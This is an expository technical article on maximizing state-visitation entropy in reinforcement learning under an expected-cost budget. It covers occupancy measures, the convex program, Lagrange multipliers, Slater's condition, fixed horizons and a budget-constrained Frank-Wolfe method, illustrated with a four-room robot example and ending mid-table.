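# Maximizing State-Visitation Entropy Under Cost Budgets: Convex Formulation, Algorithms and Experimental Evidence

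## Exploration without a task and with a cost limit

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or game-playing program, learns by trying actions and observing the results. Normally a reward signal scores each action, and the agent learns to collect as much reward as it can. In constrained entropy maximization, the agent has no task yet, so it receives no reward. Instead, it tries to visit all the situations it can reach as evenly as possible. A separate signal, the cost, marks harmful situations, and the agent must keep its expected cost within a budget. Engineers can reuse the resulting behavior once the agent has a task.

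### States, actions and costs

As an example, a robot moves between rooms in an office building. Each episode, or run, begins at its charging station. One room is hazardous because it has an open stairwell. The robot's state is the room it is in, though a real machine's state would also include its speed, joint angles and battery charge. Its actions are to try a door or stay put. An action can fail, since a wheel may slip on a threshold, so the current state and action determine only the probability of each possible next state.

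A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, a distribution over starting states and, for every state and action, the probabilities of the next state. "Markov" means that these transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent does not know the transition probabilities in advance and must learn them by taking actions. A policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. It is deterministic if it always selects the same action in the same state.

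The cost $c(s,a)$ is a number attached to each state and action. For the robot, it can be 1 for every step in the hazardous room and 0 everywhere else, so an episode's total cost is the number of steps the robot spends in that room. *CEM* (Yang and Spaan, 2023), which introduced a practical algorithm for safe exploration without a task, uses 0-or-1 costs in all its test environments. An MDP with a limit on the expected total of one or more costs is called a constrained MDP (CMDP). "Expected" means the average over very many episodes under the same policy.

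There are two common ways to add up costs over time. The first fixes a horizon of $T$ steps and counts every step equally. The second lets the episode run forever and weights step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of an immediate one. Discounting makes long problems easier to handle mathematically, but it can represent a physical limit badly. Yang and Spaan give the example of an electric vehicle limited by its battery capacity, which energy use late in the trip drains just as much as energy use early on. They therefore state their constraint without discounting.

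### How often the agent visits each state

The main object in this field is a record of how a policy divides its time. The occupancy measure $d$ assigns to each state-action pair the share of time that the policy spends there:

$$d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

The factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes the shares add up to 1. With a fixed horizon, the plain average of the probabilities over the $T$ steps replaces the weighted sum. Summing $d(s,a)$ over actions gives the state distribution $d(s)$, the share of time in each state. In *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026) interpret the discounted version by stopping the robot after a random number of steps, drawn from a geometric distribution with mean $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 99 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$. A room's share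 is the probability that the robot is in that room when it stops.

Expected cost has a very simple form in terms of $d$. The expected cost at step $t$ is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the probability of the pair times its cost. Adding over the steps with their discount weights, and then swapping the order of the two sums, collects all the probabilities for one pair into $d(s,a)$. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) writes this out for rewards, and for costs the same lines give

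$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,c(s,a) = \langle c, d\rangle.$$

Expected cost and expected reward are both linear in $d$. If the robot's policy has it spend 10% of its time by the stairwell, its expected cost is 0.1 per step. If the operator tosses a fair coin before each episode to choose between this policy and one that never goes there, the expected cost is 0.05 per step, halfway between the costs of the two policies. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) proves the linear form for both long-run averages and discounted sums.

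### Evenness as a number

Shannon entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its weight. For the state distribution it is

$$H(d) = -\sum_s d(s)\ln d(s).$$

With four states, an agent that spends a quarter of its time in each has entropy $H = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$, the highest possible value. If it spends 70% of its time in one state and 10% in each of the others, $H \approx 0.94$. If it never leaves the first state, $H = 0$. The exponential of the entropy is perhaps easier to interpret, since it acts as an effective number of states, which is 4 in the even case, about 2.6 in the uneven one and 1 for the agent that stays put.

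Entropy is concave in $d$, whereas cost is linear. A policy that keeps the robot in the first room forever has zero entropy, as does one that keeps it in the second. Choosing between them by a coin toss at the start of each episode gives an entropy of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, which is higher than the average of the two, zero. Zahavy and colleagues prove that in some MDPs, no fixed reward has the same solutions as an objective with this kind of curvature. For any fixed reward, some deterministic policy is optimal, but maximizing entropy may require a randomized policy. If the robot receives a fixed reward for each room, it can maximize its total by staying in the room with the highest reward, without dividing its time between rooms.

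In *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018) first formally posed the problem of maximizing this entropy for an agent without rewards. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), who study the constrained version in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, credit them with the formulation.

### Random actions are not exploration

State entropy is different from policy entropy, which is the randomness of the action choice within a state, $-\sum_a \pi(a|s)\ln\pi(a|s)$. Popular methods such as soft actor-critic add policy entropy to the reward to encourage varied behaviour. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the literature calls this approach "maximum entropy reinforcement learning".

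Policy entropy and state entropy can differ widely. Suppose the robot starts in the middle of a long corridor, with at least 100 cells on either side, and moves one cell left or right at each of 100 steps. If it tosses a fair coin to choose each move, its policy entropy is $\ln 2$ at every step, the maximum for two actions. But left and right steps mostly cancel, so the robot typically ends about 10 cells from where it began. Its state entropy over the run is below 3.4, equivalent to an even spread over fewer than 30 cells. If the robot always steps right, its policy entropy is zero, but it visits 100 different cells once each, for a state entropy of $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$.

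Yang and Spaan likewise point out that, in a safe variant of soft actor-critic, maximizing policy entropy tends to produce diverse behaviour but does not necessarily lead to efficient exploration of the environment.

Some papers, including that of Wolf and colleagues, maximize the entropy of the full occupancy measure $d(s,a)$ instead of the state distribution $d(s)$. This entropy equals the state entropy plus the policy entropy averaged over the visited states, so random actions also raise it. In the corridor, the ranking would stay the same, because coin tossing scores at most about 4.1 on the combined measure, which is still below 4.6.

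Yang and Spaan note that maximizing state entropy would be meaningless if episodes could begin anywhere in the building, because the starting points alone would spread the robot's visits evenly. The problem is interesting when the robot always starts from the same few states and has to travel to reach the others.

### Why explore before there is a task

Even coverage is useful when the later task is unknown. Suppose a robot will have to find an object in one of 100 places and will get a reward only when it reaches it. If the robot divides its time evenly, it visits the right place about once every 100 steps, wherever that is. If it spends only a ten-thousandth of its time there, it needs around 10,000 steps per visit, and it has nothing to learn from until the first one. Mutti, Pratissoli and Restelli, in *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate*,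 cite a corresponding formal result that a policy with a uniform state distribution minimizes the worst-case regret (the shortfall against the best possible behaviour) over goal-reaching tasks that are unknown in advance. They also report that a standard learning algorithm did significantly better on a number of difficult simulated control tasks when it started from their exploration policy.

This argument weakens when the designer knows which tasks are likely. If they all lie in the east wing, covering the whole building evenly wastes effort. Hazan and colleagues allow for this by letting the designer replace the uniform target distribution with another.

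Pratticò and colleagues list data, learned representations, models of the environment and policies as things a reward-free phase can supply for a later task. Reusing the data often assumes that someone can score the stored experience once the task is known. They argue that this assumption fails when the reward appears only once the agent reaches the goal, and that a policy that already travels widely is then more useful. They also warn that a method can discover many states during training and still produce a final policy that stays in a small region. Novelty bonuses are prone to this because they fade as places become familiar. An objective that scores the policy's own state distribution at least rewards the policy itself for covering many states.

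### A limit on cost instead of a penalty

Without a cost limit, entropy maximization does not distinguish the room with the stairwell from any other, so in a building of four rooms, a robot that divides its time evenly spends a quarter of it there. Work on unconstrained exploration can assume this problem away. Mutti and colleagues, for example, adopt a regularity condition that they say excludes unsafe behaviours and dangerous states. Such an assumption is seldom justified outside a simulator. In one of Yang and Spaan's examples, an agent exploring the controls of a power network could cause a blackout.

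A limit on cost is easier to specify than a penalty because it is in the units of the problem, such as minutes, collisions or kilowatt-hours. Subtracting the cost from the agent's objective requires someone to decide how much entropy a minute by the stairwell is worth, and few people have an intuition for that. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) makes this argument for ordinary tasks, using the example of a heating system, where thermal comfort is easier to write as a constraint than to fold into a single reward. Yang and Spaan think the need for constraints is even greater without a task, since a sensible reward for exploration is hard to design even before considering safety. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration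 in general.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* also illustrates a mathematical objection to a single combined reward with a two-state example. An agent starts on the left with probability 3/4 and on the right with probability 1/4, and only its first step counts. Moving from left to right earns +1 on the main reward and −1 on a second, safety-related reward. Staying left earns 0 on both, and staying right earns +1 on both. The second reward must average at least 0. The best policy moves right from the left state with probability 1/3, averaging 0.5 on the main reward and exactly 0 on the second. The only deterministic policy within the limit never moves, and it averages 0.25 on the main reward.

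If the two rewards are added together with a weight $w$ on the second, moving is worth $1-w$, so the agent always moves if $w$ is below 1, never moves if $w$ is above 1, and is indifferent if $w$ equals 1. No weight makes the probability of 1/3 the only optimum. This is less of a problem with entropy than with a linear reward, because entropy favours in-between solutions by itself, but the right weight still depends on the environment and is not known beforehand. Several algorithms adjust such a weight, the multiplier $\mu$, during training.

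Stated in words, the problem is to find the policy with the most even state distribution among all policies whose expected cost is within the budget $b$. As a formula, with $d_\pi$ for the occupancy measure of policy $\pi$ and $H$ applied to its state distribution:

$$\max_{\pi}\ H(d_\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle c, d_\pi\rangle \le b.$$

Since $d$ consists of shares of time, $b$ here is a cost per step. A limit of 5 hazardous minutes in an episode of 100 one-minute steps corresponds to $b = 0.05$.

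### What "safe" means here

Yang and Spaan define a policy as safe if its expected total cost over the horizon stays within the threshold. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "safe" because it limits the average cost, not the cost of each episode. For example, under the limit of 5 minutes per episode, a robot that spends exactly 5 minutes by the stairwell every time counts as safe. A robot that avoids the room in 19 episodes out of 20 and spends all 100 minutes of the twentieth there also counts as safe, since it too averages 5 minutes.

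In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) object to expected-cost limits because averaging over episodes can mask rare but catastrophic failures. They instead constrain the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average cost over the worst fraction of episodes. For the worst 5%, this is 5 minutes for the first robot and 100 for the second. Their analysis also shows that an expected-cost limit guarantees little about bad episodes. When costs cannot be negative, keeping the average within the limit ensures only that the mean of the worst 5% is at most 20 times the limit, and the second robot reaches that bound. Whether this matters depends on the harm, since limiting the average is reasonable for wear on a gearbox but poor for falls down a stairwell.

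The constraint also applies to the policy that training produces, and an agent can exceed the cost limit many times during training. Some researchers accept this and train the agent where violations do no harm. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) train an exploring agent in a controlled environment that permits unsafe interactions, then use it to guide a second agent, which has to avoid violations while it learns the real task. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated environments, sets the stricter aim of agents that respect the constraints during training.

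## The convex program and its solution

The solution to the constrained problem is a policy, but entropy and expected cost depend on the policy only through its occupancy measure $d$. An optimizer can therefore search over $d$ directly, as long as the search is limited to measures that some policy can produce. For example, a robot cannot split its time between two rooms without spending some of it in the corridor between them.

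### The set of possible occupancy measures

Linear equations, called flow equations, describe which occupancy measures are possible. Over a long run, the robot enters each room as often as it leaves it, give or take one visit. The share of steps it spends in a state $s'$ therefore equals the share of steps that lead into $s'$:

$$\sum_{a} d(s',a) = \sum_{s,a} P(s'|s,a)\,d(s,a)\quad\text{for every } s'.$$

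Here $P(s'|s,a)$ is the probability of moving to $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The shares must also be nonnegative and add up to 1. With discounting, the starting state keeps some influence. If $\rho(s')$ is the probability of starting in $s'$, the equations become

$$\sum_{a} d(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\,\rho(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a} P(s'|s,a)\,d(s,a).$$

Zahavy and colleagues give both versions. Since every condition is a linear equation or inequality, the solutions form a polytope, a flat-sided shape like a cube but usually with more dimensions. A polytope is convex, which means the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) traces the long-run version to a linear program that Manne published in 1960, and shows that the state distributions, found by summing over actions, also form a polytope.

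The budget adds one more linear inequality, which slices off part of the polytope and leaves the rest convex. With $\mathcal K$ for the polytope, the problem is now

$$\max_{d\in\mathcal K}\ H(d)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle c,d\rangle\le b.$$

This is a convex program because it maximizes a concave function over a convex set. Every local maximum is therefore global. If a better feasible point existed, the line towards it would stay in the set, and concavity would make the entropy rise immediately along that line. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) places ordinary reinforcement learning on the same polytope. With a linear reward, the problem is a linear program, with or without a linear cost limit, and using entropy instead changes only the objective.

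A standard solver can solve the program for a small MDP with known transition probabilities. Larger problems have too many unknowns for this approach, because there is one for every state-action pair. In *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Ying, Guo and colleagues (2022) test their method on a navigation task with a 200 by 200 grid of positions and five actions, which gives 200,000 unknowns. Instead of solving for these directly, they train a neural network to represent the policy.

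### Getting the policy back

Given an occupancy measure, the policy follows by division:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{d(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} d(s,a')}.$$

If the robot spends 20% of its total time in a room, and 5% of its total time choosing the left door in that room, it should choose the left door there with probability 1/4. In states it never visits, the policy can assign any action.

In the discounted case, this rule always works. Once the policy is fixed, the flow equations have one unknown per state and, because $\gamma<1$, exactly one solution. The given state distribution and the one the policy produces both solve them, so the two are equal. Hazan and colleagues use this result to show that every policy, even one that bases its actions on the whole history, has the same occupancy measure as some stationary policy, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. *A Primal-Dual Approach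 to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) cites a related theorem of Altman's that, for the constrained MDPs the paper studies, drawing one stationary policy at the start and keeping to it is also enough.

In the long-run case, if the robot always stays put, any division of time among the rooms satisfies the flow equations, because the robot never enters or leaves a room. The policy recovered from such a solution leaves the robot in its starting room forever. To avoid this, one has to pick a solution in which the robot keeps moving between all the rooms it is supposed to visit.

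Averaging two occupancy measures also differs from averaging the action probabilities of two policies. Hazan and colleagues use a six-state example to prove that entropy is not concave in the policy. Suppose the robot moves left or right twice, from a starting room through one of two middle rooms to one of three end rooms, and then stays there. With $\gamma$ close to 1, only the end rooms matter. One policy first goes left with probability 1/3, then always goes left from the left middle room and goes left or right with equal probability from the right one. Its mirror image swaps left and right. Each policy reaches each end room with probability 1/3, so its entropy is $\ln 3\approx 1.099$. Averaging their action probabilities in each room gives a policy that reaches the end rooms with probabilities 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8, which lowers the entropy to 1.082.

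So the same problem is convex in $d$ but nonconvex in the policy or in the parameters of a neural network that represents it. Ying and colleagues call this hidden convexity. Because of it, methods that adjust the policy step by step can still reach the global optimum under suitable assumptions.

### Four rooms with one hazard

For a building with four rooms, the problem is small enough to solve by hand. At each step, the robot can move to any room or stay where it is, and every move succeeds. Room 4 has the open stairwell and costs 1 per step, while the other rooms are free. The long-run expected cost per step may be at most $b=0.1$.

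The robot can produce any division of time it likes, by drawing its next room from the desired distribution at every step. Rooms 1 to 3 differ in nothing that matters, so concavity favours equal shares for them. If room 4 has share $x$, the others have $(1-x)/3$ each, and the entropy is

$$h(x) = -(1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{3} - x\ln x,\qquad h'(x)=\ln\frac{1-x}{3x}.$$

The slope is positive until $x=1/4$, so without a limit the robot would spend a quarter of its time in each room and reach an entropy of $\ln 4\approx1.386$ nats, the unit of entropy with natural logarithms. With the limit, $x$ should rise only to 0.1, which makes the optimum $(0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1)$, with an entropy of 1.314 nats. The budget reduces the effective number of rooms covered from 4 to about 3.72, which seems a small loss for cutting the time at the stairwell by 60%.

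The optimum uses the whole budget, so the robot takes an average of 100 hazardous steps in every 1,000. More generally, *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves for linear rewards that if every unconstrained optimum breaks the limit, every constrained optimum uses the limit in full. If some of the budget were left over, mixing in a little of an unconstrained optimum would increase the reward without breaking the limit. The same argument works for entropy because it is concave, so the mixture's entropy is at least the weighted average of the entropies of its parts. An operator should therefore expect the agent to use the whole budget, and should not treat it as a safety margin.

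### The price of cost and the pseudo-reward

The Lagrangian replaces the limit with a price $\mu\ge 0$, the multiplier, for each unit of cost:

$$L(d,\mu) = H(d) - \mu\big(\langle c,d\rangle - b\big).$$

Suppose that $d^*$ is within budget, that it maximizes $L(d,\mu)$ over the polytope, and that $\mu$ is zero unless $d^*$ spends the budget in full. Then $d^*$ solves the constrained problem. For any other $d$ within budget,

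$$H(d)\ \le\ L(d,\mu)\ \le\ L(d^*,\mu)\ =\ H(d^*).$$

The first step holds because the multiplier term cannot lower the objective when $d$ is within budget, the second because $d^*$ maximizes $L$, and the last because the multiplier term is zero at $d^*$.

Differentiating the Lagrangian shows what it is worth to spend slightly more time on one state-action pair:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial d(s,a)} = -\ln d(s) - 1 - \mu\,c(s,a).$$

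The $-1$ is the same for every pair, and the shares always add up to 1, so it has no effect on which policy is best. What remains is the pseudo-reward

$$r(s,a) = -\ln d(s) - \mu\,c(s,a).$$

The pseudo-reward is high in states the agent seldom visits and low where costs arise. Since $L$ is concave, $d^*$ maximizes it exactly when $d^*$ is an optimal occupancy measure for the pseudo-reward computed at $d^*$. Milosevic and Scherf give a geometric description of the same idea, in which a problem with a curved objective looks, close to the current policy, like ordinary reinforcement learning with the gradient as its reward. Frank-Wolfe, primal-dual and penalty methods all use this to apply ordinary reinforcement learning tools.

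For a closer look at a single decision, one can also give each flow equation a multiplier $V(s)$. In the long-run case, the optimality condition for each pair is then

$$-\ln d^*(s) - \mu\,c(s,a) + \sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V(s') - V(s)\ \le\ g,$$

with equality for every action that the policy uses. The constant $g$ is the average pseudo-reward per step, and $V(s)$ measures how good a starting point $s$ is for collecting more of it. This is the usual optimality equation of reinforcement learning, with the pseudo-reward in place of the reward. A hazardous corridor can be worth its cost if it leads to many rooms that the robot could not reach otherwise.

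In the four-room building, every room gives equally good access to the others, so $V$ is the same everywhere and drops out. The shares are then proportional to $e^{-\mu c(s)}$, which makes room 4's share $e^{-\mu}$ times that of a safe room. At the optimum this ratio is $0.1/0.3=1/3$, so $\mu=\ln 3\approx1.10$. The multiplier is also the rate at which the maximum entropy rises with the budget, so raising $b$ from 0.10 to 0.11 should add about $0.01\times1.10=0.011$ nats. The exact gain is 0.0104.

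### Why a fixed reward is not enough

Computing the pseudo-reward once, at the optimum, and giving it to an ordinary learning algorithm fails in the four rooms. The pseudo-reward is $-\ln 0.3\approx1.204$ in each safe room and $-\ln 0.1-\ln 3\approx1.204$ in room 4, so every policy receives the same reward, including one that never leaves the stairwell.

Choosing another fixed reward does not solve the problem. Expected reward is linear in $d$, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the polytope. The corners correspond to deterministic policies, so every fixed reward has an optimal deterministic policy. In some MDPs no deterministic policy maximizes entropy, so no fixed reward in those MDPs has the same optimal policies as entropy. Lemma 1 of Zahavy and colleagues rests on this argument.

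Whether maximizing entropy requires a randomized policy depends on the MDP. Without a cost limit, the robot can reach $\ln 4$ deterministically by walking through rooms 1, 2, 3 and 4 in a fixed cycle. Any deterministic policy in this building eventually repeats a cycle, with equal time in each room on it. If the cycle includes room 4, the robot spends at least a quarter of its time there, which exceeds the budget. Without room 4, the entropy is at most $\ln 3\approx1.099$, well below the constrained optimum of 1.314.

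The same is true when a penalty on cost replaces the limit. At $\mu=\ln3$, the function $H(d)-\mu\langle c,d\rangle$ is maximized only by the state distribution $(0.3,0.3,0.3,0.1)$, which no deterministic policy produces. By the argument of Lemma 1, no fixed reward has the same optima. An algorithm has to keep recomputing the pseudo-reward as the policy changes, so that the pseudo-reward for a room falls once the robot visits it too often.

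### State entropy and state-action entropy

The choice between state entropy and the entropy of the full occupancy measure $d(s,a)$ affects how many solutions there are. State-action entropy is strongly concave in $d(s,a)$, meaning it curves downwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction. This follows because each of its terms has the form $-x\ln x$, whose second derivative, $-1/x$, is at most $-1$ for a share $x$ between 0 and 1.

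State entropy is not strongly concave in $d(s,a)$, because it depends only on the total for each state. Suppose one robot in the four rooms draws its next room from $(0.3,0.3,0.3,0.1)$ at every step. A second, lazy robot stays put with probability 0.99 and otherwise makes the same draw. Both spend the same share of time in each room in the long run, and they have the same cost and state entropy (1.314 nats). The optimal state distribution is unique, but many policies achieve it, and some of them take hundreds of steps to visit every room. State-action entropy is 2.628 nats for the first robot and 1.364 for the lazy one, and the occupancy measure that maximizes it is unique. Ying and colleagues also prove faster convergence for strongly concave objectives.

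However, state-action entropy also rewards variety unrelated to coverage. If room 1 had a light switch, so that each action there could be taken with the light on or off, maximizing state-action entropy without a cost limit would put the robot in room 1 for 32% of the time and in each of the other rooms for about 23%. Maximizing state entropy would keep all four at 25%. State entropy therefore better describes the goal of someone who cares about which places the robot visits, although it is harder to analyse.

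### A budget of zero and Slater's condition

For any budget up to 1/4, the price in the four-room building is $\mu=\ln\frac{1-b}{3b}$. It rises as the budget shrinks:

| Budget $b$ | Hazardous steps in 1,000 | Share of each safe room | Entropy (nats) | Price $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 250 | 0.250 | 1.386 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.300 | 1.314 | 1.10 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.330 | 1.144 | 3.50 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.333 | 1.105 | 5.81 |
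| 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 1.099 | no finite value |

At $b=0$, the solution to the constrained problem divides time evenly among the three safe rooms, but no finite Lagrange multiplier $\mu$ gives this solution. The slope of the entropy is infinite at a share of zero, so a small enough increase in an unvisited room's share always adds more entropy than the penalty subtracts. The best share for room 4 is $e^{-\mu}/(3+e^{-\mu})$, which is positive for every finite $\mu$. At $\mu=10$, it is about 15 steps in a million.

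Slater's condition rules out such cases. It requires a policy that meets the limit with room to spare, so that its occupancy measure $\tilde d$ satisfies $\langle c,\tilde d\rangle\le b-\xi$ for some $\xi>0$. The condition guarantees a finite multiplier, and Ying and colleagues give a bound on its size. Since $d^*$ maximizes the Lagrangian at the optimal price,

$$H(d^*) = L(d^*,\mu)\ \ge\ L(\tilde d,\mu)\ \ge\ H(\tilde d)+\mu\,\xi,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mu\le\frac{H(d^*)-H(\tilde d)}{\xi}.$$

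With $b=0.1$, the even division among the safe rooms has zero cost and leaves a slack of $\xi=0.1$. The bound is $(1.314-1.099)/0.1\approx2.15$, about twice the optimal multiplier of 1.10. With $b=0$ there is no slack, because costs cannot be negative, so the formula gives no bound. Ying and colleagues show that the guarantee also holds for the nonconvex problem in policy parameters, provided the parameters can approximate every occupancy measure in the polytope.

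Slater's condition is sufficient but not necessary, as Wolf and colleagues point out. Suppose the robot's charging station is in room 4, and $\gamma=0.99$. The first step then has a weight of 0.01, so every policy has a cost of at least 0.01. A budget of exactly 0.01 leaves no slack, so the condition fails. But the optimal share of room 4 is now 0.01 rather than zero, so the slope of the state entropy there is finite, and any Lagrange multiplier of at least $\ln33\approx3.50$ gives the right solution.

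Wolf and colleagues also say that, under a linear cost limit, it is enough for some policy to meet the limit. The zero-budget case shows that this claim needs a qualification when the objective is plain entropy, because the slope of entropy is infinite exactly where the feasible policies lie. The same problem arises with their own objective, state-action entropy, in the charging-station example. A policy can meet the limit there only by never returning to room 4, so the actions that lead to that room have a share of zero.

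Smoothing the entropy removes the difficulty. Both Hazan and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues use

$$H_\sigma(d) = -\sum_s d(s)\ln\big(d(s)+\sigma\big)$$

with a small $\sigma>0$, the latter with state-action pairs in place of states. The slope at a share of zero is now $-\ln\sigma$, which is finite. The smoothed value differs from the true entropy by at most $\sigma$ times the number of states, or 0.004 nats in the four rooms with $\sigma=0.001$. Any price above about 6.8 then keeps the robot out of room 4 altogether. A smaller $\sigma$ reduces the error, but it raises the price needed and makes the function bend more sharply near zero, so gradient methods need smaller steps.

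If a room is strictly forbidden and the designer knows which actions lead there, removing those actions is simpler and leaves a problem that needs no Lagrange multiplier.

### Fixed horizons

The convexity of $\mathcal K$ depends on runs being infinite or discounted. With a fixed horizon, the time-averaged state distributions of stationary policies need not form a convex set. A chain of three states, $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$, shows this. The robot starts in $s_0$, and at each of two steps it either stays or moves one state along the chain. The average is taken over the states at times 1 and 2.

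A robot that always stays has the distribution $(1,0,0)$, and one that always moves has $(0,0.5,0.5)$. Choosing between the two policies with a fair coin before each run gives $(0.5,0.25,0.25)$. No stationary policy can produce this distribution. If the robot stays in $s_0$ with probability $p$, it is there with probability $p$ at time 1 and $p^2$ at time 2, so a share of 0.5 for $s_0$ requires $(p+p^2)/2=0.5$, which gives $p\approx0.618$. The robot reaches $s_2$ only by moving at both steps, which happens with probability at most $1-p\approx0.382$. It can be in $s_2$ only at the second of the two time points, so the share of $s_2$ is at most 0.191, below the required 0.25.

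The stationary robot fails because it has to use the same probability of staying in $s_0$ at both steps. A time-dependent policy can stay or move with equal probability at the first step, then stay at the second step if it is in $s_0$ and move if it is in $s_1$. This gives exactly $(0.5,0.25,0.25)$. In the discounted case, knowing the time does not help predict how many steps remain, because under the random-stopping interpretation the expected number is always the same.

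Marin Moreno, Brégère and colleagues (2026), in *Online Markov Decision Processes with Terminal Law Constraints*, write the flow equations for this case with a separate distribution $d_t$ for every time step:

$$\sum_a d_{t+1}(s',a) = \sum_{s,a} P_{t+1}(s'|s,a)\,d_t(s,a).$$

The first distribution is given, and the policy and the previous distribution determine each later one. The equations are linear again, so the possible sequences form a convex set. Dividing $d_t(s,a)$ by its sum over actions recovers the policy for time $t$. The time average is linear in the sequence, so its entropy is still concave and its expected cost is still linear. However, a horizon of 1,000 steps multiplies the number of unknowns by 1,000.

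Mixture policies, which draw one policy at the start of each run, also restore convexity. *Active Exploration via Experiment Design in Markov Chains* (2022) notes that the visit distribution of a mixture is the weighted average of its members' distributions, and that a single policy can reproduce it. With a fixed horizon, that single policy may have to depend on time, as the chain shows. This matters for CEM because Yang and Spaan use a fixed horizon. A mixture can also look better on average than in any one run. In the chain, half of the runs never leave $s_0$.

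## Frank-Wolfe methods with a cost constraint

Hazan and colleagues' algorithm for maximizing state entropy also uses mixtures of policies. It adapts the Frank-Wolfe method, which Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956 for convex programs. The method replaces a curved objective with its linear approximation at the current point, finds the best point for that approximation and moves part of the way towards it. In an MDP, this linear problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with the pseudo-reward. The method requires only a planner, which is any procedure that finds a good policy for a given reward.

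### The loop without a budget

The algorithm stores its mixture as a list of policies, each with a weight, which is the probability of drawing it for an episode. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Run the mixture and estimate its state distribution $\hat d$.
2. Set the pseudo-reward for each state to the slope of the entropy at $\hat d$.
3. Give this reward to the planner, which returns a new policy.
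4. Multiply all the old weights by $1-\eta$ and add the new policy with weight $\eta$, a small step size.

In the four-room building, suppose that costs do not matter, all policies get equal weight and the first policy keeps the robot in room 1. In each of the next three rounds, the planner adds a policy that keeps the robot in an unvisited room. Each policy has zero entropy, but the mixture reaches the maximum of $\ln 4$.

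The convergence proof follows the shortfall, the difference between the best possible objective value and the mixture's value. Let $\varepsilon_1$ be the planner's error, $\varepsilon_0$ the largest error in any estimated share, and $\beta$ a bound on how quickly the slope of the objective changes. One round then gives

$$\text{new shortfall}\ \le\ (1-\eta)\,(\text{old shortfall}) + \eta\,\varepsilon_1 + 2\eta\beta\varepsilon_0 + \eta^2\beta.$$

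The last term arises because the linear approximation becomes less accurate as the step gets longer. Each round also shrinks the errors left over from earlier rounds, so the planner's error does not pile up. After many rounds it contributes $\varepsilon_1$ in total. If $B$ bounds the slope, the shortfall is at most $\varepsilon$ after

$$T \ge \frac{10\beta}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{10B}{\varepsilon}$$

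rounds, with $\varepsilon_1=0.1\varepsilon$ and with $\eta$ and $\varepsilon_0$ both equal to $0.1\varepsilon/\beta$. The number of states does not appear in this formula.

For plain entropy, however, $\beta$ and $B$ are infinite, so no planner could use the pseudo-reward of an unvisited state, and small estimation errors would matter too much. Estimating a share of 0.001 as 0.0001, for example, raises the reward by 2.3. Hazan and colleagues therefore use the smoothed entropy $H_\sigma$, whose slope is

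$$r(s) = -\ln\big(\hat d(s)+\sigma\big)-\frac{\hat d(s)}{\hat d(s)+\sigma}.$$

The slope now changes at a rate of at most $2/\sigma$, but $\sigma$ has to shrink as the number of states $|S|$ grows, to keep the smoothing error small. This brings the number of states back into the bound, which becomes

$$T \ge \frac{400\,|S|}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{10\ln|S|}{\varepsilon}.$$

For four rooms and an error of 0.1 nats, the bound is about 790,000 rounds, although three were enough above. The bound proves that the method converges but is of little use for planning a training run. When the transition probabilities are unknown, the number of episodes needed includes a term proportional to $|S|^3/\varepsilon^6$, so halving the error multiplies that term by 64.

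### Putting the budget into the planner

Hazan and colleagues set no limit on cost, but their proof extends to one easily. It uses only one property of the planner, which is that the new policy does at least as well on the current pseudo-reward as the optimal policy would, give or take $\varepsilon_1$. If the optimal policy has to stay within a budget, a planner that searches only among policies within that budget still has this property. The planning step then becomes a CMDP with a linear objective:

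$$\max_{d\in\mathcal K}\ \langle r,d\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad\langle c,d\rangle\le b.$$

If the starting policy is within budget, every policy on the list is too. Because cost is linear, the mixture also stays within budget after every round.

The table shows this version in the four-room building with $b=0.1$, equal weights and no starting policy. In the first round all rooms have the same reward, so the solver can return any policy within budget.

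| Round | Solver's solution | Average so far | Cost | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.9, 0, 0, 0.1) | (0.900, 0, 0, 0.100) | 0.100 | 0.325 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.450, 0.500, 0, 0.050) | 0.050 | 0.856 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0.300, 0.333, 0.333, 0.033) | 0.033 | 1.207 |
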